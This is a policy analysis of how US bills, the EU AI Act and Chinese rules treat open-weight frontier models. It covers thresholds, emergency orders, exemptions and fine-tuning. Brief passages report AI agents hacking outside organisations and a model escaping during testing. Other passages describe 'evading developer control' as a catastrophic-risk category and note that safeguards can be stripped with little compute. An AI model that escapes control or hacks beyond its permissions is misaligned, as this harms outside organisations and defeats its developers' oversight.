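In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), an article by two members of Congress, describes the order as asking developers to voluntarily submit their models for a 30-day review.

While working out the details, officials also considered restricting Chinese open models. Masnick compares the July debate to the one that preceded the law against TikTok, which mixed security claims with hostility to China. The administration did not ban the models.

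Such a ban would have depended on who made a model, not on how dangerous it was or how people used it. A bank could not have used Kimi even to summarise its own meetings, while an American company could have published an equally capable model.

In August the administration settled the guidelines for its review of AI models. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the guidelines cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta might not. The review is still voluntary, though executives thought skipping it would be risky.

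The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. An American open model with ordinary hacking skills wouldn't qualify for review anyway, so the exemption matters only for models that reach the state of the art, which are the ones most worth testing. It does spare American publishers a month's delay that Chinese rivals don't face. The added risk has been small so far because the best American open models trail both Kimi and the leading closed models, but it would be much larger if a leading American laboratory decided to publish its best model.

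In September, on the day China's president visited the White House, Hedlin complained that open weights had received surprisingly little attention in a month of much talk about AI safety. He wants the government to make developing safer American open models a national priority.

### From June's draft to the FRONTIER Act

Congress began with a much broader proposal, the 269-page draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes a system of private audits after training, with $100 million a year for CAISI. The draft would not have given any federal agency the power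 to veto a model.

Obernolte's next bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is dated 22 July. It drops most of the earlier bill's other subjects but gives the government more power by adding emergency orders. It applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies in higher tiers have more duties, and to move up a tier a company must meet both a revenue and a spending threshold, measured over the previous three years.

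| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a risk plan, register, and hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also admit a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

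A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods let someone build a dangerous model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

The bill gives releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that first sold access to a model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, would therefore have to publish a second report if releasing the weights later called for a new assessment. But it could publish the report at the same time as the weights, which would give nobody time to object. The report would be far more useful if the bill required companies to publish it 30 days before the weights.

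A large developer's risk plan must explain how the developer protects "nonpublic" weights from theft and tampering. This requirement suits open models well because it covers any version the developer withheld but not the weights it released.

Under the incident rules, unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident. Most open licences authorise modification, but some forbid particular uses or changes. On a literal reading, a publisher with a restrictive licence might have to report every breach it learned about, while one that allowed any use or change would have no such breaches to report.

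### A very large company publishes its weights

Suppose a company the size of Amazon has sold access to a frontier model for a month and now wants to publish the weights. If the company meets both financial tests for the top tier, a licensed verifier already has access to its staff, systems and records. The verifier must judge whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. The verifier could consider that publication is permanent.

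The company publishes its second report. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time, but the company doesn't have to wait for one before releasing the file.

If the verifier has already found the company's safeguards inadequate, the company has 14 days to explain what it will do. The bill requires it to answer the verifier's recommendations but doesn't clearly require it to follow them, although later regulations might. So a company could publish weights after a bad assessment without automatically breaking the law, and the Commerce Secretary would need to issue an emergency order to stop it.

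This is still a significant improvement on the voluntary review, which exempts American open models. An outside expert would at least see the problem and tell the government. The verifier also has to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

### A publisher with little money

A start-up with $20 million in revenue that spent $400 million developing an open model, using 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train it, would belong to the lowest tier. It would have to publish a report, but it wouldn't need a risk plan, an auditor or a verifier.

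The report must include any catastrophic risk assessments the developer made under its risk plan. This company has no plan, so it could describe the model's languages and intended uses and omit the assessments. It could publish a model that is excellent at hacking without testing for that ability.

Even a well-funded laboratory stays in the lowest tier unless it meets both financial tests. One that spends $5 billion but earns only $40 million would have the same duties as the start-up. Companies that give their models away are more likely to be in this position than companies that sell access, so the revenue test tends to favour publishers of open weights, however dangerous their models are.

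A small company shouldn't have to pay for the full system of audits. But a basic requirement to test every model above the compute threshold would close most of this gap, especially if CAISI offered to run the tests.

The bill applies to companies in "interstate or foreign commerce", so on paper it also covers a Chinese publisher that does business with Americans. But a fine would be hard to collect from a company with no American assets.

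### A small company modifies a covered model

The five-person company discussed earlier downloads a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and uses another 10<sup>21</sup> to fine-tune it on legal documents. Its version is probably a frontier model under the bill, because the bill counts the operations used in the original training as well as in later fine-tuning.

It is less clear that the company is a frontier developer. The bill defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" a frontier model with the required computing power, and the company itself used only one hundred-thousandth of that amount. However, the definition of the threshold includes "the original training run", and a government lawyer could argue that this covers a run by somebody else. If that argument succeeded, the company would have to publish a report before selling its legal software, and could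 face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it broke the rule.

The reading based on the company's own compute is more sensible, but it also exempts someone who uses the same small amount to remove a model's safeguards. The bill has no separate duty for that person, so Congress would need to add one.

### When help is already public

The emergency powers depend on the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. For deliberate misuse, the most important possibility is that the model gives someone help that is "not publicly available" with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber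 weapon.

Excluding publicly available information makes sense because a model that repeats a textbook adds little danger. The bill also excludes information available in a similar form elsewhere, but only if the source is not a foundation model, the type of general AI model the bill covers. A publisher therefore can't excuse dangerous instructions by pointing out that other AI models provide them.

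But the phrase about help has no such limit. Amazon could argue that a new model's hacking help is already publicly available because anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and get the same help. Accepting that argument would write a form of marginal risk into the law, and developers could then cite each release to justify the next.

The phrase could excuse the first model to reach a new level of danger, because the help that model provides becomes publicly available once the developer publishes the weights. A court would probably reject an interpretation that disregards a risk because the release itself made the dangerous help public. Congress could clarify this by stating that help from the model itself or another foundation model doesn't count.

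The single-incident rule also leaves out many crimes. If a published model helped attackers break into 60 hospitals in separate incidents, each causing $20 million in losses, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no single attack would meet the financial test. An attack that seriously injured more than 50 patients would still count. The bill is aimed at disasters, so it would do little about the steady rise in ordinary attacks that officials saw in autumn 2026.

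### What an emergency order could reach

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. He could issue a provisional order before his department had completed a full assessment. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the department would then have to decide within 30 days. The provisional order would expire after 45 days, or a week after the hearing decision if that came sooner. Before it expired, the Secretary could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days. He could renew the final order any number of times, with a new finding each time.

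This timetable suits a closed model because the company can switch the model off, repair its safeguards and ask the Secretary to lift the order. Anyone bound by the order who violates it risks a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison.

An order could also work well on an open model before release. The Secretary may restrict particular kinds of access, so he could let a company keep selling a model through its own service while forbidding it to publish the weights. But he would first have to know about the danger. He might learn of it from a very large company's verifier, or from the risk summaries that large developers must normally send every three months. A small publisher has no verifier and sends no summaries, so Commerce might not learn about its model until the release is announced.

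If the Secretary serves the order two days after publication, the result depends on who has the weights.

| Who has the model | Likely effect of the order |
|---|---|
| The publisher and its affiliates | They must stop offering it |
| A download site that works with the publisher | It must probably stop once it knows about the order |
| A hospital that runs its own copy | None, unless it is acting together with the publisher |
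| An independent company that has fine-tuned it | Probably none |
| A criminal | None in practice |

The bill extends an order to fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, and to later models trained largely on its output. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act "in concert or participation" with them, so it covers few of the people who have a version of the model.

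The publisher would also have a good argument for getting the order lifted, because the Secretary must rescind it if the suspended activity would no longer pose an imminent catastrophic risk. Once thousands of people have the file, the publisher can say that putting its own copy back online would add almost no risk.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from another improvised measure like the June letter that led Anthropic to switch off two models. It might also hinder the government, because an order telling an independent download site to remove weights in effect limits the developer's release, and the site could argue that no other law allows such an order. If Congress wants the government to be able to act against such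 sites, it should say so in the bill.

### The states keep their rules on use

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act covers a narrower set of subjects but has no expiry date. Rep. Trahan's office says the preemption clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

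States could still regulate people who use or deploy AI, enforce general laws on fraud and discrimination, protect children, and control their own agencies' use of AI. A state could therefore require the heart clinic to check whether its model underrates women's symptoms, even if the clinic had fine-tuned an open model. The clause overrides duties concerning catastrophic risk, which does not include misjudging one clinic's patients.

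The bill puts federal officials in charge of infrastructure-style duties for the biggest developers and leaves most rules about how AI is used to the states. It is less clear whether a state could forbid the release of a dangerous model, as New York's legislature first wanted, because a ban isn't obviously a rule about transparency, audits or incident reporting.

### The Senate tries a duty of care

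Senate negotiators discussed a more general approach in September. The legislation described in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give federal courts a role. Under a version reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

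A duty of care could fit open weights better than a list of procedures, because it would apply to the decision to publish. A company that knew people could remove its safeguards with a few examples would struggle to show that it was reasonable to rely on them. The disadvantage is that a publisher might not learn what counted as reasonable until officials or a court judged a release it could no longer undo.

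A coalition of campaign groups thought the Senate should go further. Its members included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and ARI, the group that wants AI designated as critical infrastructure. In a letter dated 16 September, the coalition called for, at a minimum, binding safety standards set by the government rather than companies, mandatory independent evaluations, and federal rules that states could strengthen (ARI, 2026). The letter doesn't discuss open weights.

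Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported disputes in the Senate talks over how far AI safety legislation should go. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

### Anthropic's draft and the SAFE AI Act

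In October Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's controls.

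These thresholds are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, but the checks are weaker. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, whereas the House bill makes verifiers prove their independence and obtain a licence. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment didn't depend on the result. According to The Next Web, the government would also have to convince a court before blocking a model. Under the House bill, the Commerce Secretary could act first, and a court would normally review the decision only after a final order.

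Going to court first gives companies better protection against a political or careless decision. But a developer could publish open weights before the judge ruled, so the court would need the power to freeze the release for a few days while it heard the case. After the draft leaked, Anthropic told The Next Web that the wording on state laws wasn't precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

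A third proposal came from House members Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. They released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and Targeted News Service dates the discussion draft to 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, lists safety plans, incident reporting, outside review and civil penalties. The bill would also give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

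The clearest difference from the House bill is that California or New York could impose stricter duties on publishers, since Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". In their announcement, the sponsors don't mention open weights or a licence for developers, and they don't explain who could sue after a disaster. Publishers need to know whether the emergency authority applies before a release and whether it binds anyone who already has a copy.

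### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't become law by then expire, so sponsors will have to introduce them again.

| Proposal | How the government could stop a model | State laws on frontier developers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce issues an emergency order, with court review later | Overrides them on three subjects | Needs a new introduction in January |
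| Senate draft | Details under negotiation | Would override them | Talks stalled in late September |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce goes to court | Would override some | Company promised to revise it |
| SAFE AI Act | Emergency authority | Leaves states free to go further | Discussion draft open for comment |

The change of control probably helps the SAFE AI Act most, since two of its three sponsors will be in the House majority and its approach to state law is close to what the campaign groups requested. Obernolte will be in the minority, but Trahan's support gives the FRONTIER Act a route into the new Congress. Its text is also a useful starting point for negotiators because it spells out deadlines, appeals and penalties.

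Any bill will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. His administration has accepted voluntary testing for the strongest closed models but exempted American open-weight ones. Democrats could probably get broader support for rules on incident reporting and independent testing than for a power to stop an American company from publishing its weights.

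## How has the European Union approached the choice?

The European Union regulates both AI models and their uses in one law, the AI Act of 2024. Companies that supply general-purpose models to the European market have duties under the act, and the developers of the most capable models have heavier ones. Separate duties cover AI systems for high-risk uses such as hiring. Developers who publish a model as open source are excused from some paperwork but must still meet any safety duties that apply. The rules on models are now in force, but the duties for high-risk uses won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

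### Critical infrastructure as a place where people use AI

The AI Act lists critical infrastructure as one of the settings where an AI system can be high-risk, alongside education, employment and border control, but it doesn't treat any model as critical infrastructure. The critical infrastructure category covers safety components in, for example, road traffic control and the supply of water, gas and electricity.

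Suppose a water company downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and uses it in two systems. One adjusts the chlorine in drinking water. Because its failure could make people ill, its supplier would have to manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The other summarises maintenance reports and would not be subject to those duties, even though it runs on the same weights. An amendment in July 2026 made this distinction clearer. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that AI that only assists users or improves performance is not automatically high-risk if its failure would not endanger anyone.

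Whether the high-risk duties apply also depends on how a supplier describes its system. In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidance under which a company that markets a system for almost any purpose takes on those duties unless it excludes high-risk uses. The duties could apply to a firm selling a general assistant built on Kimi. A developer that publishes only weights supplies a model, not a finished system, so it comes under the Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models.

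### What counts as open source

That chapter contains an exemption for open-source models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets it. They don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A publisher has to meet three conditions:

1. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require people to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. It can't limit the model to research, forbid redistribution or demand a separate licence from companies with many users.
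2. The publisher can't charge for the model, even indirectly. Free access for academics with a fee for businesses counts as charging. So does offering the model only on a website that shows advertisements, or collecting users' personal data for anything except security.
3. The publisher must make public the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations.

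DeepSeek's usual MIT licence appears to meet the first condition. DeepSeek can sell access through its API, because optional paid services don't count as charging if people can still use the free version fully. Kimi K3's licence almost certainly fails, because it requires large companies that sell access to the model to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Meta's Llama licences have a similar problem, because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

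The Commission allows some restrictions for safety. A licence can forbid uses that pose a significant risk to the public, provided the ban is proportionate and doesn't unfairly target particular groups. A publisher can also verify users' identities before they download the model, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country. A mild version of the gated download that Seger and colleagues proposed might therefore still count as open source, although anyone who passed the check could repost the file.

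None of these conditions requires a publisher to release its training data or code. Some models that qualify as open source under the Act would therefore not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

### Which duties fall away

| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Exempt open-source model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
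| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents, protect the model | No | No | Yes |

The Commission reasons that formal documentation is less necessary for an open model because people can already learn a good deal about the model from its release. But they can't tell from the weights what the developer trained the model on or whether it respected copyright, so the duties on training data and copyright still apply.

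This reasoning suits researchers better than companies such as the heart clinic's software supplier. The developer of a closed model would have to tell the supplier about the training and testing data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An exempt publisher has to describe only how to use the model and what it can and can't do. The supplier will need more information than that once the high-risk rules apply to its product.

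The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause to public health, safety or society. Openness justifies waiving transparency duties but not testing, because it doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

### The 10<sup>25</sup> presumption

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bills. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the parameters a model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, slightly more than the Act's threshold.

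DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold, yet V3 was the basis for the R1 model that alarmed American AI companies a month later. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and it can also change the threshold.

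A company that trains a small model on a larger model's answers doesn't have to count the computing used to train the larger one. A publisher could therefore release a small model that has much of a powerful model's ability but stays below the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. Under the American FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an emergency order against the larger model could cover the smaller one too.

A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, so the Commission should learn of a large open model months before anyone can download it. This early notice is the system's most useful feature for open weights, because officials can still ask for tests or safeguards before the model is released.

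The developer can argue that its model, despite the computing used, doesn't match the most advanced ones. The developer must prove this, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The developer can't rely on the model's safeguards in its argument, which is sensible when other people can remove them. However, the standard is relative, and the Commission's guidelines state that the level of the "most advanced" models is expected to rise. An open model that falls far enough behind the leading models might leave the class while being as good at hacking as the previous year's best closed model. Moonshot's release rule for Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same weakness.

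### Duties that last as long as the model

The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks found. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and misuse. The Commission expects developers to assess and reduce risks continuously throughout a model's "lifecycle", which starts with the main training run and includes any later training by the same developer. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore count as one model, despite the jump in hacking ability between them.

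After release, a publisher of weights can still test its own copy, warn users and report any incidents it hears about. The Act's preamble calls for security throughout the lifecycle only "if appropriate", so the duty to prevent theft of a version's weights plausibly ends once that version is published.

Developers have difficulty reducing risk in copies of a model that other people hold. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, therefore steers open-weight publishers towards precautions before release, as Özcan and colleagues explained. Signatories also send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

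The guidelines also call for more thorough risk assessments "before key decisions" in a model's lifecycle. Publishing the weights is clearly one. If the Commission insisted on a full assessment at that point, and enough time to read it, the lifelong duty would become a serious check before release. But the Act doesn't require a publisher to wait for approval.

A developer can refuse to sign the code and comply another way, as Meta chose to do in 2025 (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). A developer that does this must explain its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

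### How much a modifier may change

Someone who fine-tunes a published model can become the provider of a new one, with duties of their own. The Commission applies this rule when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, it checks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> for models with systemic risk and 10<sup>23</sup> for other general-purpose models.

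| Original model | What the modifier knows | Modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk, trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The training figure | 6.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| The same model | Nothing about its training compute | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| No systemic risk, trained with 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations | The training figure | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| The same model | Nothing about its training compute | 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

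The five-person company that uses 10<sup>21</sup> operations to train on legal documents does not become a provider in any row. In the first row, it could do more than 66,000 times as much training before becoming one. In the second, the limit is 20 times lower for an identical model, only because the publisher did not disclose its figures.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the new one does too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties. The Commission accepts that few modifications now reach the threshold and expects more to do so as fine-tuning grows.

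The one-third rule protects ordinary fine-tuning well but is a poor way to detect someone who removes safeguards. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used only 300 million tokens. On a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, that takes about 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. If the original model's training took 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the attack uses less than a twenty-thousandth of the one-third threshold.

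The Commission could still argue that removing the safeguards significantly changed the systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only indicative. But the Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", so a hobbyist who posts the result anonymously might fall outside it. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, instead judge a modified model by changes in its behaviour. This test could catch a dangerous modification that used little compute, though it would take more work than adding up operations.

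### What the Commission can enforce

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards, restrict or recall a model, and fine its developer. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 million in turnover could therefore be fined up to €15 million, which could bankrupt it. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

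In September, a Commission spokesman responding to questions about OpenAI's agents said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recalling an open-weight model would achieve less than recalling a closed one, since private copies would survive. The guidelines also treat the developer that uploads a model as its provider, rather than the site that stores it, so an order to Moonshot wouldn't automatically bind Hugging Face.

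The AI Act evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use formal powers if those fail (CADE, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

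The first prominent case concerns closed models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is uncertain whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that have not reached the market, but under the guidelines a model's lifecycle begins with the main training run. Whether the Act applies before release matters even more for open-weight models, because the developer controls every copy only until then.

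European regulators also worry that companies using Chinese models may be taking on significant risks without realising it, including through open-source software that relies on Chinese AI, according to *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026). Some of Europe's largest companies already use these models. Siemens, for example, has built Alibaba's Qwen into software that manages products from design to disposal (Huxiu, *欧盟的“有条件需要*, 2026).

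In January 2025, before the AI Act's rules for AI models applied, Italy's data protection regulator blocked the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app over its handling of personal data. The order affected the hosted service, and Italians could still download the weights and run them privately.

### What the amendments postponed

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU delayed them to allow time for technical standards. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in regulated products, including medical devices. Systems already in service before the relevant date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, though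 it is unclear how this applies to public authorities.

For now, the EU has more power over Moonshot than over a water company that uses Kimi to control chlorine. Older laws on water safety and medical devices still apply, and the water company is easy to inspect because it is in Europe, whereas Moonshot is in Beijing. But national authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, and many governments are behind. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

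The same amendment bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Suppliers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban also covers systems put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such material. This could affect fake sexual images, which Kapoor and colleagues identified as a real added risk of open models. But because the ban applies to AI systems, it may not cover someone who publishes only an image model's weights.

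### Software stewards and a missing liability law

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law from 2024, takes a lighter approach to open-source software. It covers the security of software and connected devices, and its main duties apply from December 2027. A company that sells software must design it securely and fix flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. A "steward", such as the foundation behind Log4j, supports free software that other people use commercially. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it helps develop the software, report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The authorities can't fine a steward for breaking these rules.

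Moonshot and Amazon probably wouldn't qualify as stewards, because they publish models as part of a business, and it is unclear whether a file of weights counts as software under this law. But a publisher could still carry out a steward's duties after releasing a model. Those duties would suit a university consortium with a modest model much better than duties that assume it can monitor every user.

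A larger gap in European compensation law is that the new product liability rules don't help a patient when the heart clinic's model leads to unfair treatment but no injury. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on carelessness. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after governments and Parliament failed to agree.

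The patient must now rely on national law, and will often have to prove both that the firm was careless and that its carelessness affected her place in the queue. The withdrawn directive would have helped her less in a claim against a model's publisher, because its disclosure rules covered high-risk systems but not the general-purpose models those systems are built on.

### Does the exemption favour foreign publishers?

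One complaint about the open-source exemption is that it helps Chinese companies compete with European ones. A Chinese developer that gives away a model trained with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations does not have to prepare technical documentation or appoint a representative in Europe. A European start-up that pays for its research by selling a closed model of the same size has to prepare the documentation, while the free Chinese model drives down the price the start-up can charge.

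The reply is that the exemption depends on the licence, not the developer's nationality. France's Mistral can use it for the models it publishes, and so can a European university. European companies that build on free models save money whoever made the models. The exemption excludes models with systemic risk, so it shouldn't cover the strongest Chinese models, which compete most directly with Europe's best. The EU also supports open models of its own. A Council of the EU document mentions €50 million from the Horizon Europe research programme and €20 million for a project called OpenEuroLLM, but these sums are small compared with the cost of a leading model.

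The reply is right about the text of the law, but enforcement is less even. Mistral has offices in Paris that officials can visit. An exempt Chinese publisher still has to respect European copyright law and summarise its training content. But if the publisher has no representative in the EU, the Commission may struggle to make it do either.

A foreign publisher can also shift its duties onto its customers. Under the guidelines, if it clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company becomes the model's provider and must document training it had no part in. A publisher that put such a ban in its licence would presumably lose the open-source exemption, but it would no longer need it.

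The EU could narrow the gap by requiring commercial publishers above a certain size to appoint a European representative, even when their models are otherwise exempt. That would cost a company like Alibaba very little, and volunteers and universities could stay exempt.

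## How have China and other countries approached the choice?

China has mainly regulated AI services offered to its public, so companies that only published weights had few duties. In October 2026, Beijing added a check closer to publication by requiring companies to register certain AI technologies before exporting them. South Korea places safety duties on developers of the largest models, open or closed. Britain, Japan and India rely mostly on rules for particular services and uses, or on voluntary guidance.

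### What China's 2023 rules cover

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. Providers are responsible for that content as if they had produced it. They must exclude banned material, such as calls to overturn the socialist system, and act against users who break the law. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

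The measures treat a model as a technology and regulate the services built with it. A company that only uploads a weights file hasn't generated content for the public, so the measures probably don't cover it. They also exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, which the law firm Han Kun (2023) reads as covering research and internal use. However, the definition of a provider includes those who offer services through an API or "other means", and a regulator could try to stretch that phrase to cover downloads.

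If a company in Shenzhen builds a homework app on Kimi, the company becomes the provider, with all the duties above, even though Moonshot trained the model. If the app produces illegal content, the company must stop it and correct the fault, for instance by retraining the model, which it can do without Moonshot's help because the weights are open. A factory that uses the same model to summarise its own maintenance records has none of these duties.

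The best-known Chinese publishers also run apps or sell API access in China, so the measures apply to that part of their business. Under a technical standard from February 2024, providers building on someone else's model were to choose one that had been filed with the authorities, which gave publishers another reason to deal with regulators.

China's rules don't quite treat open-weight models as either critical infrastructure or general-purpose tools. A company's duties begin when it opens a service to the public, whether people use it to write poems or study medicine. The rules give officials considerable control over what Chinese users see, but do little about a foreign criminal who downloads a Chinese model.

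### Support for openness, with warnings

In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which warned that flaws in an open model could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious versions. The framework is guidance, so publishers can ignore it without breaking the law. The committee had produced version 3.0 by September 2026, according to Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter *AI Safety in China* (2026).

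A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted a model AI law in 2024 that would reduce or remove liability for people who release free, open-source AI, if they could show they had a proper system for managing its safety. That condition is sensible because it rewards the work a publisher can do before release. But China has not passed a general AI law. A group at Nanjing University has since proposed a short one that would leave the details to later regulations, as AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports.

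China's government strongly supports openness in AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 promoted open-source AI and encouraged universities to give students credit for contributing to it. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" at a conference in Shanghai. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating this as a promise to allow every release, because Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. The phrase "open source and openness" also dates from a 2017 plan, which predates today's language models.

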